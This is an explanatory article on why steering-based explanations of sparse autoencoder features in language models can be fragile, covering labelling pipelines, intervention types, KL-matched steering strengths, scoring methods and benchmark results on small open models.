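# Why steering-based explanations of language model features can be non-robust

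## Features, labels and steering

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network from the numbers the network computes. In a large language model, these numbers form long vectors, which researchers commonly break into features, which are directions they treat as single units of meaning or function. They describe each feature in a few words and often support the description by steering, which means forcing the feature up or down while the model runs and observing how the output changes. A steering-based explanation is a claim about what a feature does that rests on these outputs, whether researchers used them to form the claim or to confirm it.

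Steering-based explanations can be fragile. A careful researcher may describe the same feature differently after changing the prompt, steering more strongly, or using another layer or comparison. Most of the evidence comes from open models with roughly 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, and it is unclear how well it applies to the largest models.

### Activations and logits

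A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, written h below. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities and uses these to choose the next token.

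An intervention in a middle layer therefore reaches the output only through the layers above it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a feature's direction determines the immediate change to the activation, but not how later attention, feed-forward layers and normalisation carry that change to the logits.

### Sparse autoencoders

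Single coordinates of an activation make poor units of meaning, because one coordinate is typically active in unrelated contexts. A common hypothesis, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises, is superposition: the model packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It first encodes the activation into a list of feature values,

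z = ReLU(E h + e)

and then decodes the list into an approximation of the activation it started from:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here E and e are learned weights and offsets, b is a constant vector, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Newer SAEs use other cut-offs instead. Each feature i has a fixed decoder direction dᵢ and a value zᵢ that varies from token to token. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the feature values, which makes most of them zero on any given token.

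*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to models as small as Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. Their dictionaries had up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token. Smaller dictionaries are still in use. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses 16,384 features per layer on Google's Gemma-3-27B, with 10 to 20 active at a time.

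The approximation is never exact. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, and steering methods handle it differently.

### How a feature gets its label

SAE features come without names. Researchers usually name each one by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking a second language model what those texts have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model being studied and recorded every feature's values. For each feature, they showed an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their values listed. The explainer then wrote a short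 description of the feature, called a label. To test the label, another model used it to predict which unseen snippets activate the feature. A million labels cost about 200 dollars.

An explainer's labels depend on which snippets it sees. Paulo and colleagues found that when the explainer sees only the snippets that activate a feature most strongly, its labels tend to be concise and specific but miss the rest of the feature's activation range, whereas sampling evenly across that range can produce labels too broad to mean much.

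A label of this kind describes the sort of input text on which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and still have no function. To find out whether it has one, researchers have to intervene on the feature.

### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which accompanies an SAE release for the open Qwen models, gives the common form:

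adding: h′ = h + αd

The number α is the steering strength. Positive values amplify the feature and negative values suppress it.

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value c, whatever value it had before. In the version of Templeton and colleagues, the activation splits into the SAE's approximation and the reconstruction error; they change one feature value in the approximation, leave the error alone, and let the model run on from the sum. Since nothing else moves, the net effect is a push whose size depends on the feature's current value z:

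clamping: h′ = h + (c − z)d

Ablation is the special case c = 0, which removes the feature's contribution wherever the feature is active:

ablation: h′ = h − zd

A toy example in two dimensions shows how the three differ. Suppose an SAE has two features, A with decoder direction (1, 0) and B with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), and no constant term. On one token, A has the value 2 and B has the value 1. On the next token, A is 0 and B is still 1. All the interventions below act on A.

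| | First token (A = 2, B = 1) | Second token (A = 0, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (2.7, 0.7) | (0.5, 1.0) |
| Add with α = 3 | (5.7, 0.7) | (3.5, 1.0) |
| Clamp to c = 5 | (5.7, 0.7) | (5.5, 1.0) |
| Ablate | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.5, 1.0) |

Adding and clamping give the same vector on the first token but not on the second, where clamping has to push by 5 to reach its target while adding still pushes by 3. Clamping removes the feature's variation across the text, while adding preserves it. Ablation does nothing on the second token because the feature is already inactive there. It only tests contexts in which the model already uses the feature, so it can't show what happens when a feature is amplified where it was inactive.

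The effect of steering also depends on how the edit is implemented. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, edit the feature value, decode, and continue from the decoded vector without restoring the error. In the toy example, clamping A to 5 this way gives (5.6, 0.8) on both tokens, which removes the difference between them. To avoid this, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) adds the decoder direction directly to the activation. Hoang and colleagues solve the problem for ablation by comparing two decoded vectors, one with the feature and one without, so the error does not affect the comparison.

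Besides clamping, *AbsTopK* (2025) describes directional ablation, which removes everything along a feature's direction at every layer. Ablating A changes the second token's vector to (0, 1.0), even though A was off there, because part of B points in the same direction as A.

The meaning of "strength 10" varies between papers. For Templeton and colleagues, it is ten times the feature's highest value in the SAE's training data. For Arad and colleagues, it is ten times the largest value that any feature takes on the current prompt. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, scale the direction to length one and then multiply it by the strength. Their sweeps run to ±1000 on Qwen3-1.7B, whose activations have an average length of about 1,577 at the steered layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the average length is 35, they run to ±10.

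### Steering vectors

Steering does not need an SAE. It can instead use a steering vector, which here means a direction computed from contrasting prompts. The best-known method for computing one is contrastive activation addition, from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes, this method uses pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answers, one that shows the target behaviour and one that does not. At one layer, the activation for the second prompt is subtracted from the activation for the first, and the differences are averaged over many questions. Activation addition, an older related method, uses a single pair of prompts and adds the result at only one token position, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains.

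Researchers choose a behaviour before building a steering vector, but may be uncertain whether the vector produces it. SAE features are learned without a specified behaviour, so it can be unclear how to label them.

### Golden Gate Claude

Feature steering became widely known in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues described a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activating texts were almost all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a steered version online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars, and wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story.

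The demonstration involved two claims, which the paper tested separately. The first was specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. To test this, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activating examples per feature on a four-point scale. The second claim was that the feature influences behaviour, which they tested by steering. The steering evidence is stronger because the label came from texts where the feature was active, while the test used prompts where it was not, so the prediction could have failed.

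Still, this was one very concrete concept, steered at one layer and at a strength well outside anything the model produces by itself. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results usually required values outside the normal range, and that the right value varied by feature. At around a hundred times a feature's maximum activation, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics and reported mixed results, partly because steering a feature did not always have the effect suggested by the texts that activate it.

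### Two uses of steering

Researchers use steering both to produce explanations of features and to check them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) does both. To produce a description, it amplifies a feature on 32 random prompts, lists the tokens whose logits change most, and gives the list to a language model, which writes the description. To check a description, from this method or any other, it generates three sets of text, one with the feature amplified and two with other, randomly chosen features amplified. A judge model then picks the set that fits the description, with a one-in-three chance of being right by guessing.

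Steered text can test a description of a feature only if someone wrote the description before seeing that text. A description written afterward is still untested, however well it fits, and running the same prompts again at the same strength would not test it. Testing it requires new conditions, such as different prompts or another strength.

A check also needs a baseline. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) generates each answer three times: without steering, steering with the feature, and steering with a random direction of matching size. A judge rates how strongly each answer expresses the target concept, and the feature gets credit only for the amount by which its rating exceeds the higher of the other two. Without the random direction, a researcher could credit the feature with changes that steering by the same amount in any direction would cause.

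### What makes an explanation robust

An explanation is robust if it still holds when prompts, steering strength, layer, sampling and controls vary within a stated range. The range is part of the claim because a feature can't be expected to behave the same way at a hundred times its maximum activation. For example, "amplifying this feature at the middle layer, at five to ten times its maximum, makes the model bring up the bridge in ordinary chat" is easier to defend than "this is the bridge feature". A robust explanation may still not be the whole truth, since it can omit much of what the feature does.

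Nine things can vary in a steering test, and published work has settled each of them in different ways.

| What can vary | Choices in published work |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Gur-Arieh and colleagues: three open-ended openings such as "I think". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen: three introspective questions and three practical requests |
| Strength | Templeton and colleagues: typically up to 10 times the feature's maximum. Gur-Arieh and colleagues: four increasing levels per prompt |
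| Sign | Templeton and colleagues: amplifying a code-error feature made the model invent an error message for correct code; suppressing it made the model ignore a real bug |
| Layer | Templeton and colleagues: the middle layer. Tan and colleagues: layers 9 and 20 of Gemma-2-9B |
| Token positions | Templeton and colleagues: every position. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*: only those after the prompt |
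| Sampling | Paulo and colleagues: random draws at temperature 1. Tan and colleagues: always the likeliest token |
| SAE | Hoang and colleagues: three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the same layer |
| Control | Tan and colleagues: no steering, and a random direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues: two other features |
| Judge | Tan and colleagues: a language model's ratings. Arad and colleagues: a count of words from a fixed list |

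Changing the prompt, strength, sign, layer or token positions changes what the model computes. Another SAE may have a different direction with a similar label. Changing the judge or the control can reverse the verdict even when the steered text stays the same. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the standard protocol as taking a label from a feature's top activating texts, then validating it by steering that single feature at one typical strength. This test can show that the label fits under one combination of settings, but not which settings the fit depends on.

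## How explanations are drawn from steering and tested by it

Automated descriptions of language model internals did not use steering at first. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe single neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, based on the texts that activated each neuron most. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity on other texts. Later that year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues causally tested such descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. According to a summary by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions. A description could therefore predict when a neuron was active and still be wrong about what the neuron did.

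Later methods try to catch such errors with steering, or to avoid them by describing a feature's outputs from the start.

### Describing a feature by the tokens it promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe a feature by its outputs. The cheaper one, VocabProj, does not steer at all. It treats the feature's decoder direction d as if it were the model's final activation, and converts it into logits:

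w = W · LayerNorm(d)

Here LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation and W is its output matrix, so w contains one logit for every token in the vocabulary. An explainer model, GPT-4o mini, writes a description of the feature from the 50 tokens with the highest logits and the 50 with the lowest. The formula skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it is a poor approximation for features in early layers, and VocabProj's descriptions did worst there.

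TokenChange, the steering method already described, lists the tokens whose logits change most under amplification. It averages each token's change over all positions and passages, and the explainer sees the 20 tokens at each end of the list. Averaging makes the list stable but hides variation between contexts. If a feature promoted legal terms in contracts and insults in dialogue, the explainer would see a mixture of the two, with no sign that context mattered.

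Both methods can only describe what single tokens can express, so they may fail on a feature that tracks something else, such as position in the text. But they work for features that no collected text activates, which the usual labelling method cannot describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features of Gemma-2 2B and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, built from the output tokens and descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the features from SAEs trained on the activations between layers, and 9% of those from SAEs trained on feed-forward outputs.

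### Matching descriptions to steered text

In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' three-way test, a judge model is given a description of a feature and must pick that feature's steered texts over those of two random features. Each feature has a set of 12 texts, made by continuing three short openings for up to 25 tokens at each of four clamping values, two positive and two negative. Half of the texts therefore come from pushing the feature down. But the descriptions do not distinguish the tokens a feature promotes from those it suppresses, so a description can pass without getting the direction of the effect right.

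The test is also fairly easy because the rivals are random. The label "animals" would probably be good enough for a feature about cats, unless one of the rivals also concerned animals. A harder test would use rivals with similar decoder directions. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels did not distinguish between features that were similar in this way.

### Why researchers fix the KL divergence

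The same steering strength can barely affect the output for one feature and severely degrade it for another, so comparing descriptions at equal strength would partly measure how much steering changed the output in each case. Very high strengths are also a problem because, as Paulo and colleagues note, steering can then force the same output whatever the prompt, and such an effect is trivial to describe.

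Both groups therefore choose each feature's strength so that the push changes the model's predictions by a fixed amount. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in the form that Paulo and colleagues use is

KL = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / p′(t) )

where p(t) is the probability of token t without steering, p′(t) is its probability with steering, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The value is zero if steering changes nothing. Suppose a model is split evenly between two next tokens. With natural logarithms, steering that shifts the odds to 81–19 gives a KL divergence of about 0.25, and a shift to 90–10 gives about 0.51. Paulo and colleagues search for the right strength by repeated halving, and stop within 10% of the target.

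Gur-Arieh and colleagues use targets of 0.25 and 0.5. When they repeated the test on 800 features with targets of 0.5 and 1, the scores were similar but the text was more degenerate. This is some evidence that the average score doesn't depend much on the exact target, but it doesn't show whether individual features got the same verdict with both sets of targets.

Fixing the KL divergence equalizes only the average effect of the pushes on the model's next-token predictions. A feature with little influence on the output needs a larger push to reach the target, which may take it far beyond its normal values. Two features can also have the same average effect when one slightly changes the predictions on every prompt and the other greatly changes them on a single prompt.

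### How descriptions score

On SAE features from Gemma-2 2B's activations, descriptions based on activating texts passed the three-way test 49.2% of the time. TokenChange descriptions passed 54.9% of the time and VocabProj descriptions 56.5%, each with a margin of error of 2.2 points. A judge that guesses would be right a third of the time, so these rates overstate how often the judge recognised the right set. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses blindly, it recognised about 24% of the features from text-based descriptions and 35% from VocabProj descriptions.

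Oddly, VocabProj did at least as well as TokenChange, even though only TokenChange involves steering the model. One possible reason is that the test uses weak steering on short texts, where the most direct effect of a direction may dominate.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also test descriptions on the input side. A model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first group activates the feature more on average. Text-based descriptions did better than output-based ones on this test, but by only 3.5 points (roughly 56.6% against 53.1%) when the explainer saw the tokens from both VocabProj and TokenChange. Combining activating texts with output tokens worked best on both tests, scoring about 67% on the input side and 66% on the output side. But after the same correction for guessing, about half of the features are still unrecognised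 in steered text. Features of feed-forward outputs were harder still, and the best descriptions reached only 45–50%.

For 100 features of Gemma-2 2B, the researchers manually compared the text-based description with VocabProj's, using only descriptions that had passed both the input test and the steering test. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, VocabProj gave a broader version of the same concept, and for another 23 the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature activated on competitive business text and promoted the concept of war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear relation. So two quite different descriptions of the same feature can both pass the two tests.

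### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues replace the multiple-choice question with a number. Their intervention score measures how much likelier a description becomes once a scorer model has read steered text:

S = average of [ log P(description | steered text) − log P(description | normal text) ]

The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of" and then the description. If it gives "numbers" a probability of 0.5% after normal text and 2% after steered text, that pair of texts contributes log 4, or about 1.4, to the score. A description therefore scores well only if it fits the steered text better than the normal text.

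For each feature, the researchers collect 40 passages that activate it and cut each one off at the first token where the feature is active. They use ten passages to write the description. An explainer model is given the next tokens whose probability rose most under steering, and it summarises them in a few words. The other 30 passages are used for scoring. The model being studied continues each one for up to eight tokens, once with the feature's decoder direction added and once without. The explainer is not given these passages, so the score tests its description on new text. But both groups of passages come from texts where the feature was already becoming active, so a good score does not show that the description holds elsewhere.

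Two controls support the method. On Gemma-2-9B, descriptions of trained SAE features scored higher than descriptions of features from an SAE with random weights, and higher than the same descriptions shuffled among features. Scores were higher in later layers. They also rose with the target KL divergence, so a feature's score depends on the steering strength used to measure it.

The same experiment found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and a standard input-side score, which measures how well a model can use a description to tell correctly marked active tokens from wrongly marked ones. The two scores graded different descriptions, one written from activating texts and the other from steering effects. The result therefore suggests that features that are hard to describe by their inputs are, on average, slightly easier to describe by their outputs, not that good labels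 make bad predictions about steering. For example, one feature at layer 32 made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of the texts that activated it. Arad and colleagues turn this difference into separate input and output scores for each feature.

### Success against coherence

Steered text can match a feature's description and still be incoherent. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures both how often steering produces the intended concept and how coherent the output remains. It uses ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, and counts a success whenever the word or phrase appears in a 30-token continuation. Llama 3.1 8B rated whether the text was grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Human raters scored 100 outputs per steered model and mostly agreed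 with Llama 3.1 8B's ratings, with correlations from 0.71 for outputs from GPT-2 small to 0.94 for those from Llama 3 8B.

SAE features did poorly in this comparison. They needed larger changes to the activation than two simpler methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens, which derive a direction for each vocabulary token from the model's output matrix. The lens methods got the target word into roughly 50% and 60% of outputs while keeping average coherence within one point of the unsteered model's. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

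Bhalla and colleagues blame the weak SAE results mainly on wrong labels. A feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to concern beans, including coffee beans, so amplifying it raised mentions of coffee only some of the time. This explanation is plausible, but their success measure also favours the lens methods, because it looks for particular words and the lens methods' features are tokens. An SAE feature that made the model write about espresso machines without using the word "coffee" would count as a failure. A low success rate could therefore mean that the label is wrong, that the feature has little effect, or that the word list is too narrow.

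Other studies use a model to judge whether the concept is present. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) drew 300 features at random from each SAE, labelled them, and steered those with valid labels at a fixed strength of 5 on three prompts. GPT-5.1 then rated whether the steered output was more or less related to the label than the unsteered output, on a five-point scale where 3 means no difference and 4 or more counts as success. A model judge can recognise paraphrases that a word list misses. But the steered model sampled its text randomly, at temperature 0.7, so two outputs may differ in topic even without steering. Separating that variation from the feature's effect requires repeated samples or a random-direction control.

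### Asking the model what a feature means

In another group of methods, the steered output is itself the explanation. SelfIE and Patchscopes, both from 2024, insert an activation into a prompt that asks the model what the activation means. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix et al., 2024) applies this to SAE features of Gemma 2B. Its prompt asks for the meaning of the word "X". The method replaces the activation at "X" in an early layer with the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a chosen scale, and the model then completes the definition. This requires no activating texts and no second model.

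An explanation's wording depends heavily on the steering scale. When the scale is too low, the same feature yields contradictory explanations, presumably because the signal is too weak for the model to detect. When it is too high, the definitions are generic enough to fit almost any word. The useful range lies in between and differs by feature, so a researcher who tries only one scale may get a fluent but wrong explanation.

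Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to pick the scale automatically. They first used the similarity between the feature's direction and a later activation at the end of the prompt, which shows whether the model has picked up the signal. But this similarity keeps rising after the explanations have turned generic. They also tried the entropy of the answer's first word, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. Entropy often dips at scales between 30 and 50, close to the scale that gives the best explanation, but its lowest point is usually at smaller scales and sometimes at zero. A weighted combination of the two measures worked better than either alone.

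Even then, the explanations agreed only modestly with existing labels. A judge model found that they matched text-based labels for about 51% of features when it was given all 32 scales, and 54% when it was given only the three that the combined measure ranked highest. The researchers then graded 100 of the disagreements by hand, twice. Under a forgiving standard, the self-explanation alone was right in 33 cases and the text-based label alone in 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The results changed largely because of features like one that activates most on "compile", where the text-based label names the word and the self-explanation gives its broader meaning. Whether self-explanation did better therefore depended on how exact an explanation had to be. The existing labels were also a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few texts.

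The wording of the prompt can also affect the explanation. In a comment under *Self-explaining SAE features*, a reader reports that replacing "word" with "concept" in the question slightly changed the explanations at a higher scale. At high scales the explanations also drifted towards letters of the alphabet, because the model was partly defining the placeholder "X". A shorter prompt with a neutral placeholder gave more consistent results. This was one person's informal trial on a few features, but it's easy to repeat.

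Training can make such explanations more accurate. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to describe features of its original version. On features held out from training, a judge gave the trained model 76 out of 100 for agreement with the existing labels. The untrained model scored 40, even though the researchers tried five scales for each feature and kept the best explanation. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, so much of the gap between the two models could be closed without any insight into the feature.

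The size of the improvement depends on the score used. On a second score, which measures how well a description predicts the feature's activations, Li and colleagues report 45.1 for the trained model, compared with 36.4 for the untrained one and 43.3 for the existing labels. Both scores concern when a feature is active, because the training labels come from texts that activate it. A trained explainer can therefore write a good text-based label without being able to predict what steering with the feature would do. Activation oracles, a 2026 method, also train models to describe activations in words.

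### Steering on a blank image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) extend the method to models that read images, in which a vision encoder turns an image into vectors and a language model answers questions about the image. They trained SAEs on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They then showed the model a plain white image, added one feature's decoder direction at every position in the encoder, and asked what it saw. Using a black image or random noise instead of the white image gave similar results. Replacing the feature's direction with a random one of equal length gave substantially worse results, so the descriptions depend on the feature.

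Steering alone produced worse descriptions than showing the model the five images that activate the feature most. To test a description, the researchers generated new images from it and checked whether they activated the feature more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, descriptions from steering scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Descriptions from the top images, shown with a heatmap of where the feature was active, scored 0.791. A hybrid method that steers the model while showing it the top images scored highest, at 0.838.

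Steering seems to help because the top images share content besides what the feature responds to, while the blank image used for steering has no such content. If a feature responds to branches, and most photographs of branches in the collection contain a bird, an explainer may describe the bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. For Gemma 3's features, descriptions based on top images with heatmaps named an animal in 125 cases where steering had described the background. The hybrid method's descriptions still did so in 116.

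This evidence is about visual features and may not carry over to text. A white image is close to an empty input, whereas any text prompt that asks for an explanation already has a topic and a style. The researchers also chose one steering strength using a set of 500 features, so it is unclear how much an individual description would change at another strength.

### AI agents as feature researchers

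Tan and colleagues reverse the task in SAEScientist-Bench. An AI agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or clinical symptoms, and has to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The agent writes test texts, sees which features they activate, and submits one feature. The benchmark steers with that feature only after the agent submits it. The researchers ran ten agents three times on each of the benchmark's 20 tasks.

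The agents were good at finding features that respond to the right texts. The best agent at separating texts about the concept from misleading controls, Kimi K3, scored 92.9 out of 100, while reference features picked by experts scored 98.9. The best agent at steering, Grok 4.6, scored 31.5, while the reference features scored 57.8. These two steering scores correspond to average gains of about 1.3 and 2.3 points over the better of the two controls on the judge's scale from 0 to 4.

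The gap is better read as a measure of how little selective activation guarantees about steering than as purely the result of poor research by the agents. The agents chose features from activation data and could not try steering before submitting, whereas some of the expert features came from public presets for steering. The benchmark also tuned each new feature's steering strength on five prompts to limit broken text, but kept a fixed strength for the expert features.

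Two cases illustrate this in opposite directions. On the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a feature that was only weakly active on Portuguese text and ranked far below the expert's choice. Steering with it scored 88.8, slightly above the expert feature's 85.0. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature even though its own tests had found it more active on an English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). Steering with that feature had no effect.

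The agents also misread their own test results. While looking for a clinical symptoms feature, GLM-5.2 tested its candidate on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, and the feature responded strongly. GLM-5.2 dismissed the response as negligible and submitted the feature. When the benchmark steered with it, the model answered a request for a short self-introduction with a rambling medical history. The feature apparently tracked the format of clinical documents. A judge who looked only for clinical content might have passed it, and the steering score would not have counted the damage to the output, since Tan and colleagues report broken text and ignored instructions separately.

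### Choices that can change the explanation

Nearly all of these results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Besides the strength, sign, control and other settings of any steering test, the experimenter has to settle how to write and judge the description:

- What evidence the explainer sees. Ferrando and colleagues showed the same kind of top images in two ways. Descriptions scored 0.791 when a heatmap marked the active regions and 0.723 when the inactive regions were blacked out.
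- Which model writes the explanation, and with what instructions. In the blank-image experiments, scores rose as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that their output-based and combined methods are sensitive to the explainer's prompt.
- How to combine several kinds of evidence. Giving the explainer all the raw data generally worked better on the input test, while joining separately written descriptions worked best on the steering test.
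- Which prompts to steer on. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately leave out questions with one right answer, such as an integral, because a feature about unicorns has no natural place in the reply. Their success rates therefore describe favourable prompts.

- How much text to generate. The studies here use 8, 25 or 30 tokens in their tests of steered text, and a longer text gives a target word more chances to appear.

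- What counts as a match. A word list, a multiple-choice question and a rating scale can disagree about the same text, and so can a strict and a lenient grader.

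## Why a feature's label often fails to predict its steering effect

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) detects a feature with its encoder weights, but steering uses only the feature's decoder direction. SAE training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activation from few active features, so it doesn't test how that direction affects the model's output.

A label written from activating texts is at best indirect evidence of what steering will do. Such a label often predicts the effect, since a model that has just read about coffee is likely to keep writing about coffee. But it can also predict poorly. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B that is active mostly on forms of the word "contact", which makes "contact" a good label for the texts that activate it. When they amplified the feature, however, the model kept writing "lenses". The feature seems to make the model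 continue as if it had just read "contact", and "lenses" often follows that word.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt a definition with two conditions. Part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept appears in the input, and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. A label based on activating texts addresses only the first condition. Ronge and colleagues also cite a footnote in which Templeton and colleagues report that, in Claude 3 Sonnet, the effect of ablating a feature correlated much better with an estimate based on its decoder direction than with how active the feature was.

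### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues measure the two sides separately. Both of their scores use a list L of the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most, which they find by converting the direction straight into logits, as VocabProj does. The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature:

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

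The set T holds the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 sentences.

The output score comes from a small steering test. The researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience,", amplified the feature at strength 10, and found the token from L that the model now ranked highest. With r for that token's rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary,

P = (1 − r/V) × p

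output score = P with steering − P without steering

Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any token with a realistic chance of appearing. The output score is therefore roughly how much steering raises the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

One layer-8 feature was active on forms of "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was only 0.000005. Moderate steering had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The list of tokens it promoted consisted of forms of "hair", and at a suitable strength the model wrote fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess. None of the activating tokens in T were on that list, so a label based on them would probably not have mentioned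 hair.

Arad and colleagues measured input and output scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. Few features scored high on both, although they show this in a scatter plot and don't give a percentage. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Features in between had low scores on both. About 60% of all features had output scores below 0.01, even though the test steered them strongly.

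Selecting features by output score improved steering. The researchers continued 50 short prompts by up to 20 tokens and counted the tokens from L in each text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 for all features to 1.1–1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random made no significant difference. Selection also helped among late-layer features alone, so the improvement did not come only from favoring late layers.

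This test is somewhat circular, since the same token list defines both the output score and success. A better test is AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for comparing steering methods, in which a judge model gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, presence of the concept and compliance with the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

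| Steering method on Gemma-2-9B (instruction-tuned) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that figure compares their selected features with AxBench's original results. Compared with their own rerun of that baseline, selection raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The average for selected features also excludes concepts whose features fell below the threshold. The output score is therefore useful for finding features that steer well, but many concepts may have no such feature. Because the score comes from steering with one prompt at one strength, it cannot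 show that a feature's effect is stable.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

These failures might come from poor SAEs, in which case better ones would have labels that predict steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how accurately a judge model could use its labels to predict which unseen texts activate each feature. To score steering, they steered 100 features from each SAE, using five instructions to choose each feature's strength and five others for the AxBench ratings.

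They then compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse, corrected for ties. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

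Even this weak relationship may partly reflect differences in sparsity. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation fell to 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative in the two least sparse groups, but most of these figures are uncertain because each group had only 15 SAEs.

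The study compares whole SAEs rather than individual features, so it can't show whether, within one SAE, the features with the most accurate labels also steer best.

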